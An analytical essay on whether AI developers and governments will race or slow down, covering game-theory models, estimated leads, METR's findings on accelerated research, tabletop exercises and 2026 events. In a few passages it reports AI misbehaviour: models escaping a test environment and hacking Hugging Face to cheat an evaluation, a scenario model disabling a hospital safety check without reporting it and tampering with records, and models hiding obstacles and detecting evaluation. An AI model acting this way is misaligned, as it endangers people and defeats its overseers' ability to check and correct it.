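Ngo doubts that a government would race anyway if it also feared its rival, because domestic issues have usually mattered more. During the Cold War, the United States could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union if it had been united, but it was preoccupied with conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam. Racing was most intense in the space program, which required little from the rest of the economy.

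The history supports his argument less than it seems to. The United States was fighting in Vietnam largely because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so the war is equally an example of foreign competition causing domestic trouble. An AI race could also resemble the space program more than a general mobilization, since a few companies can run it with their data centers while the rest of the country argues about other issues.

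Ngo tentatively rejects the claim that governments will keep racing. He says it is still undecided whether the two countries will race each other into disaster, and he mainly opposes making the race the starting assumption. *AI 2040* organizes the president's options around how to deal with China and mentions a version of Plan A that begins at home only as an aside. Ngo thinks a treaty would last longer if it grew out of domestic regulation, and that a deal imposed from the top could help whoever signed it consolidate power.

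Larsen defended the framing by saying that people already think and talk this way, particularly in Washington. Thezvi agrees with him, but concedes to Ngo that the United States isn't running a full, planned race against China and probably won't start one soon. He contrasts that with the present situation, in which the government lets OpenAI and Anthropic go as fast as they like, tries to deny China chips, and dismisses most proposals for restraint because they might help China win. This second kind of race requires very little from the government and would be enough for Plan D, so a full-speed race could still happen even if Ngo is right that no president will mobilize the country for superintelligence.

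Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms. By August he had also moved closer to Ngo on domestic regulation, as his regret about the scenario's early years shows. But he did not accept Ngo's further charge that *AI 2040* "buys too uncritically" into a sudden takeoff in capabilities.

Ngo based the charge on the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has done in the world. He thinks that someone who saw today's benchmark scores 10 or 20 years ago would have imagined a transformed society, with AI making far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, wielding political power or at least wiping out large numbers of office jobs. He offers several possible reasons this hasn't happened. Neural networks may rely on memorization more than people do, which would make them look more general than they are. Or groups of AIs may struggle to build on one another's work, as he thinks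 academic psychology has, despite employing many brilliant people for decades. This last possibility would be a problem for *AI 2027*, whose intelligence explosion depends on hundreds of thousands of AIs doing research together.

Kokotajlo answered by citing his forecasting record. He had overestimated some effects of AI, notably on persuasion, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI had contributed more to economic growth. He also thinks Ngo overlooks probably the most important effect, which is that the companies use AI to speed up their own research. Since that exchange in July, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has provided at least one of the breakthroughs Ngo said were missing. AI doesn't hold political power, and mass unemployment among office workers hasn't happened.

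Ngo's median forecast is that over the next 10 to 20 years, control of AI will gradually become about as important geopolitically as control of the American or Chinese military is now. That would give voters and party leaders several elections to become alarmed and act. If AI research goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as under Plan D, there may be no election in that time.

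## Whether a leader can afford to slow down

Race forecasts assume that a leading developer can pause to work on safety only until its rivals catch up, when it must resume development or fall behind. Plan C in *AI 2040* is a decision to use up the lead in this way. The committee in *AI 2027* has a lead of only two months.

Suppose an American company is two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. It can pause for one month on its own and still be a month ahead when it resumes. If it pauses for four months, its domestic rival will catch up after two unless the rival pauses too. Getting the rival to pause would require an agreement between the companies, a merger or a law, but not China's consent, because the leader would still be two months ahead of the Chinese company at the end. If the pause lasted a year, the Chinese company would take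 the lead after six months, so the US government would need a deal with China or a way to slow China against its will.

Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping. At 80 percent of its normal speed, the company would lose one month of its lead every five months, so its two-month domestic lead would last ten months.

A company can pause safely only for as long as its lead over the nearest rival, so a law that stopped every American company would triple the time available in this example, from two months to six. But if the company uses its two months on a model that turns out to be harmless, it will have none left for a later model that is dangerous.

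The argument also assumes that a company could not accept finishing second. If it trusted its rival to be just as careful, it would have little reason to mind who finished first.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

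A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

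In an example where µ and *e* both equal 1, two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3, and the runner-up can beat that by choosing a safety level slightly below 0.3. The runner-up would then have almost a 30 percent chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets from losing. So the leader has to cut its safety level until the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. This happens at 0.2, which equals the leader's lead and leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

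If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could stay at a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and it would get the same payoff, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, by letting the leader finish. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader can therefore be more cautious if it makes losing less frightening for its rival, for instance by promising to share the benefits, if the rival believes the promise.

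When neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005 because an AI at this level works half the time. The cut would also add one percentage point of risk to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

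In the case where each team knows only its own capability, the safety level is half that capability. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, and every other team chooses less. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
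| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and his colleagues, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will calm the race. Plan A depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so information only helps them judge how much risk to take. Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

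These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety takes away one unit of speed and always reduces risk by the same amount, whereas some real precautions may greatly reduce risk with little delay. Lifland's estimates for Plans C and D imply something like this. The more useful result is that two teams can each act sensibly and end up worse off than if both had chosen complete safety. With no information, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 at equilibrium. Complete safety by both would raise that to 0.5, but each would then be tempted to reduce its own safety a little.

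### Why winning may not be worth it

The teams in that model choose how carefully to build AI, but not whether to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) ask whether two states would want to race to superintelligence at all. They accept two assumptions behind the usual case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous.

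The danger of war follows most directly, by much the same reasoning as MAIM. China would have a strong reason to attack an American project that could neutralize Chinese nuclear weapons, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a Chinese attack. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then America would have no need to race. America might keep its progress secret, but data centers on this scale are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can still win, which requires a very close race with no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for using a lead to slow down for safety, because a lead long enough to be useful may also be long enough to provoke an attack.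 Better security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

A state that gets through this stage could still lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probability, but they argue that only a very sudden jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, and that such a jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if control works, the few people in charge could use the system at home, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

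Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument works only with the values given here.) If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a little trust would be enough to justify it.

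The result depends on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, much like the one in Armstrong's model. The two views therefore differ over whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clean victory is worth 20 and any failure is worth nothing. A state with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers has a 51 percent chance of getting past them all, so racing alone is worth slightly more than 10. At 70 percent each, the chance drops to 34 percent and racing alone is worth about 7.

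Katzke and Futerman also give an example that requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome equally bad. Because 10 percent is less than 20, it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home. If these raised the total risk of building to 40 percent, the United States would need to be only 60 percent sure.

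In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But these arguments apply to governments that see the dangers clearly. A government that expects to keep control and doesn't fear an attack would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies may be in one too, even if their governments aren't, because extreme concentration of power would harm the country, but a chief executive who expects to hold that power may want it. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a better argument that governments could agree to stop the race than that companies will stop it themselves.

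### How far ahead anybody is

How long a leader could pause depends on the size of its lead. *AI 2027* had the leading American company three to nine months ahead of the others in late 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the real gap between the top American companies at about zero to two months.

They published the grading in February 2026, mainly to see how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, with 100 percent meaning on schedule and 50 percent meaning half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within categories before combining the results, which gave an overall pace of roughly 65 percent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In July they added that newer data pointed to about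 75 percent by their preferred method.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. At the February pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted it to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

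Their estimate of the gap between companies is less solid than these figures. It is a judgment about a whole industry, and they don't name the leader. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it no longer makes sense to describe any company as ahead, because each leads in the areas it has concentrated on. The objection is fair, but if rivals are already ahead of a company in some areas, it has even less reason to think it has time to pause.

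Outsiders can easily misjudge a lead. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). On October 1, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 53 points on an index of general ability, according to 新智元's *刚刚，谷歌Gemini 4 Argon杀回前三！* (2026). A competitor that had relied on SemiAnalysis's verdict to decide how long it could safely pause would have underestimated how soon Google would return to the frontier.

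With a gap of zero to two months, the leader in the earlier example could pause for a few weeks at most. But a close race makes a common rule more attractive, because a company that is level with three others gives up very little if the government slows everybody down, much less than a company with a valuable nine-month lead would.

### Three companies a month apart

In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an AI Futures Project scenario from January 2026, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are a month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. Some executives want more time to fix their models before releasing them, but they lose the argument to others who say that whoever releases first will get the customers and the investment.

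One of NeuroMorph's models then removes a safety check from hospital software, which kills four patients. The company finds that the model had detected the danger but not reported it, and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent. Its next model seems better behaved. NeuroMorph can't rule out that the problem has only become harder to see, but it starts using the model internally because OpenBrain is pulling away. Elaris, more cautious from the start, keeps its models reasoning in text that people can read, and falls behind despite having more computing power. It uses NeuroMorph's work to catch up on safety research before adopting the faster, unreadable kind of reasoning.

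In October a whistleblower exposes the evidence against Agent-4, as in *AI 2027*. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the White House decides Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down.

The government can do this partly because the race is so close. A company that stopped by itself would fall behind, but if the government stops one company, the country still has another that is nearly as advanced. It also has a second AI, built by different people, to check the first. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is far ahead of its domestic rivals, so shutting down Agent-4 leaves the United States with nothing comparable until OpenBrain can build a replacement.

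Even so, the United States loses its lead because of the shutdown. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and by November DeepCent is ahead. The President then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20 percent of its total to alignment and control. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the government is somewhat more competent, so the scenario doesn't show that closer competition alone would make a shutdown likely.

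### Whether automated research widens the gap

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. But faster research gives the leader more time to pause only if its rival doesn't speed up as well. Suppose the leader pauses when it is ahead by ten months of progress at the old human pace. A rival still working at that pace would need ten months to catch up, while one whose own AI makes it five times faster would need only two.

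There is now good evidence that research has sped up at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in computing power for training.

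A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. If both findings are right and nothing changes, Anthropic would gain on Google by the equivalent of a year's ordinary progress every year, and a two-month lead would grow to 14 months after one year.

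It would be rash to conclude that this is happening, because METR measured how quickly test scores rose, while Google assessed its research process from end to end. One company could fit both descriptions. Google's message has also changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed quickly in two months, or the statements may differ because a safety report has to say whether the company has crossed a danger threshold, while an interview is a chance to impress customers.

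METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers' work to speed up by much more than double. Better algorithms supply only part of that progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times faster than before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these matter about equally, the speed-up in algorithms is only the square root of the speed-up in work, so the work has to go four to nine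 times faster. After several months the easiest discoveries are gone, and Cotra puts the necessary speed-up today at about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic employees informally estimate a twelvefold speed-up.

On these assumptions, a company whose AI makes its researchers ten times faster finds better algorithms only about three times faster. A rival without such AI could match that pace with ten times as many chips for experiments. Automated research should therefore widen leads less than the speedup of individual researchers suggests, and a company with many chips, such as Google, may be able to stay close without the best automated researchers.

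That could change if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the current speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's contribution to research was behind that schedule, so this part of their grading is out of date, at least for Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

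Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently thinks it knows things that its rivals don't, which is some evidence that it leads in methods. The redactions also mean that a rival deciding whether to pause would have to guess how fast Anthropic is moving.

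Even the leader may learn this late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date of those models. That delay is twice as long as the largest lead that Lifland and Kokotajlo think any American company has over the next one.

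## How companies and governments have acted when given reasons to slow

Race forecasts predict that warnings about AI will change what leaders say more than how fast they build. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain carries on despite a leaked safety memo and demands for a pause. Simulations can test this prediction, but the second half of 2026 is a better test because real companies and governments received several warnings within a few months and had to respond.

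Some of the responses were only statements, which are weak evidence of willingness to slow down, since even the chief executive of a company that is racing might well call for everyone to slow down together. A commitment is better evidence if keeping it requires giving something up. The best evidence is slowing that outsiders can measure, such as a training run that starts late or a finished model that the company doesn't use.

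### What players do in simulations

The AI Futures Project has run roughly 100 tabletop exercises. Most turn into a race, and leaders who change their minds usually do so too late. The outcome seems to depend heavily on who plays the American president. One participant took part in two variants of the exercise. In the first, the president was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real president to be. The president led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant noted that China has much less leverage than the United States.

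Two games can't prove much, but they suggest that the rules don't force a race. In the second variant, the people playing companies, Europe and the safety community mostly did what they expected their real counterparts to do. If players usually behave this way, the results partly reflect what they already believe about how chief executives and presidents would act. People who attend an exercise run by the *AI 2027* team may also share many of the team's beliefs, which would make the games less independent of the forecast than their number suggests.

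Intelligence Rising, another game about competition over AI, gives a somewhat different picture. It typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, worked with Shahar Avin and two other colleagues to look for patterns in 43 games, drawing on the experience of facilitators who had run them over four years. They found that players repeatedly reached international agreements but then had trouble making them hold. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically.

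This is better evidence that rivals will negotiate than that they will slow down. It comes largely from facilitators' observations, so it can't give a reliable percentage of games that end in a race. Players try to cooperate both in these games and in the AI Futures Project's, but in one set they usually try too late, and in the other their agreements are fragile.

RAND, a research organization, has tried a narrower design in its Day After AGI exercises. Players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend how the president should respond to a single crisis. RAND ran one of the scenarios four times. This is closer to a decision officials might really face, but all the players are on the American side, so the exercises don't test how a rival would react to a cautious recommendation.

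Players in all these games also face no real consequences, since racing doesn't risk anybody's life and stopping doesn't lose them investors or an election. It isn't clear which of these missing consequences matters more, so role play could make either racing or restraint look more likely than it is.

### A break-in and a letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this on their own to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

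A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signers included senior executives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, counted 1,224 signers. He wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter noticeably raised his hopes, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could get this much support.

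OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

The letter is good evidence about opinion inside the companies. *AI 2027* had reported, from personal conversations, that most people there didn't expect to need a slowdown. By July 2026 more than a thousand of them thought the government should at least prepare for one, and Kokotajlo soon lowered his odds of a full-speed race. But the letter didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and the companies gave up very little by endorsing it. Even a company that intended to race until its rivals agreed to stop could have endorsed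 it.

### The leader asks to slow down

In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies ask for regulation because they are losing, but in September 2026 the request came from a company that was winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

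Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first called for one. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to stop later models from doing so. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models show the problems well enough to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

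His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

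Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything by itself. But that step could make later promises more believable, because a rival would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for what it was doing.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf was more suspicious. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A general slowdown could protect the company in front, but that company also has the most to lose from slowing down alone. Karpf's objection is therefore weaker against anything Anthropic does before its rivals agree to match it.

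OpenAI was the first to give something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. The people at OpenAI who wanted to hold the model back prevailed, unlike in the AI Futures Project's scenario about three competing companies, where executives who want more time to fix a model lose the argument to those who want to release first.

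The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps one or two extra months for a new model. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. In the system card, its technical report on the model, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when testers were evaluating it, which makes good results harder to trust.

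Shelving a release also differs from the central decision in *AI 2027*, which is about using a model inside the company. Withholding a model from customers costs the company revenue, but it needn't slow an intelligence explosion if researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

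The accord now has deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anyone will soon be able to check whether the companies have met the first deadline. But a company could meet both deadlines without delaying the training of its next model.

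Auditors could still matter for a later slowdown. The employees had asked for tools, and any limit on a company's research would need tools that include people who can see inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocates steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed. But a government that wanted to race safely might ask for the same auditors, so the accord doesn't show whether the administration intends to slow down or to race safely.

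The United States and China had announced their own agreement a few days earlier, after Xi Jinping visited the White House. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a channel for communicating about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. So despite the American name, the two governments have not opened negotiations about whether to build superintelligence.

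Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November his government was a little more ambitious. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences as they competed for supremacy.

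Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not what the word means. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree to limit their strategic nuclear weapons until 1972. The hotline made an accidental war less likely while the arms race continued. Two governments racing to develop AI could likewise want a channel for AI incidents, because it could keep an escaped model from causing a military crisis without slowing either country's research.

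### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the clearest case of a company slowing itself, Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now start in January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

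The delay was mainly meant to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident forced the decision. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland and Kokotajlo were right in February that the gap between these companies was at most two months, a six-week delay could use up most of a lead.

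The delay looks smaller when measured against the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, it makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in nearly 23 months. Losing six full weeks would reduce that to about 20 months. The company would probably lose less, because its researchers can work on other things while they wait. Gaining the extra year that Amodei thought could make a large difference would take about nine such delays.

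Anthropic also promised a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first small step toward a legal speed limit. He suggests that the law should start with 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. (The nine-month limit that the AI Futures Project gave as an example in August is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's.)

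The effect would depend on how often new models arrive. If a company trains a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the latest model out of capabilities research about 16 percent of the time, and researchers could still use the previous one. A 90-day wait would have a much larger effect, because each model would become available for this research only when its successor was finished, leaving researchers always one generation behind.

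Olle Häggström calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

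Häggström thinks the companies should stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise awareness of the danger. Scott Alexander has argued against this, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied in favor of it. Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects a race to end badly, but he opposes the one kind of slowdown that doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because employees and customers come to expect them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

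In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. He likes that good practices spread through recruiting, but he thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. He does agree with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's view is a significant concession from a leading chief executive, since fear of China is the usual reason for refusing to slow down at all.

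Amodei's theory can be tested in the coming months. If Anthropic's example is as powerful as he thinks, we should expect OpenAI or Google to adopt a waiting period of its own before any law requires one.

### What outside forecasters expect

Forecasts from people who didn't write the scenarios would help, but only if the questions are about something that would slow a race, such as a limit on training runs or a compulsory waiting period. If someone had asked in early 2026 whether the United States and China would agree on anything to do with AI safety by December, the answer would now be yes, because of the dialogue and the incident channel. A forecaster who had confidently predicted that might still have thought a slowdown very unlikely.

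Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked professional forecasters and subject experts how policies on AI hardware would affect the number of developers at the frontier in 2030. A developer counted if its training runs used at least a tenth of the computing power used at the forefront. According to Aldred's report, the forecasters gave a 51 percent chance of more than ten such developers in one case and 68 percent in the other. If there are more than ten, an agreement to slow development would have to bind many more developers than the handful now in the lead. The forecasts don't cover how likely anyone is to sign such an agreement.

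Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, which is the most important recent news for binding American regulation. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (*Transformer*, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but would still need Trump's signature. It gave no probability, and "much more likely" could mean a rise from 5 to 15 percent or from 30 to 60. The judgment also covers AI legislation in general, and many strong laws, such as those on liability, would not affect the pace of research.

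### Racing, restraint or both

| | Words | Commitments | Measurable slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July) | Prepare to slow AI if necessary | None | None |
| Amodei's first essay (September) | Companies must slow down | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | None |
| US–China talks (September–November) | "Minimum guardrails" | A dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model fell short of OpenAI's standards | None | One release canceled, with another model out in November |
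| White House Accord (September) | Companies should police themselves | Safety teams and auditors by December 31 | None |
| Amodei's second essay (November) | The law should require waits of 60 to 90 days | A 14-day wait | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

The two cases in the last column, which occurred within ten weeks, are the best evidence of restraint. Both companies gave up something they could have used against their rivals without waiting for a law or an agreement. These cases show that competition does not make every voluntary delay impossible.

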